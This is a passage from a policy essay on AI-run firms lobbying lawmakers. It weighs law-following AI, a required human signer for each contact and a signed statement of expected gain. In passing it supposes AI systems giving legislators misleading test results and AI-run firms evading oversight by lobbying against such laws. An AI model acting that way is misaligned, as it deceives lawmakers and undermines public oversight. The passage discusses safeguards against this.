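Law-following AI would still make good lobbying rules more effective, because it would comply even when nobody was checking. Canada's lobbying commissioner has said that lobbyists who use AI must act in good faith and take reasonable steps not to mislead with the data they share (Cnockaert, 2026, *AI in lobbying*). If a law imposed the same duty on AI systems, a law-following one could not give legislators misleading test results. But a legislature would have to pass that law first, and companies could lobby against it.

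### Should a person answer for every message?

A legislature could require a named person to take responsibility for each contact with a lawmaker on a company's behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something similar for AI agents in general, a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. A rule for lobbying would have to specify a human being, because a company is also a legal person and an AI-run firm could otherwise name itself.

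If a person had to sign each letter, investigators would have someone to question, and the company would need someone willing to sign. Mass lobbying would also become time-consuming again. If the signer took five minutes to read each letter, 1,000 letters would take about 83 hours.

A company could get around this by paying someone to sign letters without reading them. The people who tried AI-Voyager rarely checked its sources, and someone paid to approve thousands of letters would have even less reason to. Fines for false statements that the signer should have caught would help, but not much if the company had told the signer almost nothing about its plans, because each letter might be accurate.

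The rule could also burden small groups and discourage people from exercising their constitutional right to petition the government. Applying it only to paid contacts on behalf of organisations, and only above a minimum number of contacts, would reduce both problems.

It would be more useful if the signer also had to state what the company expected to gain from the requested change. Companies would object that such figures are confidential and uncertain, and would have some reason to understate them. But an AI-run firm would usually have estimated the gain when deciding whether to lobby, so an investigator could compare the signed figure with the firm's records.
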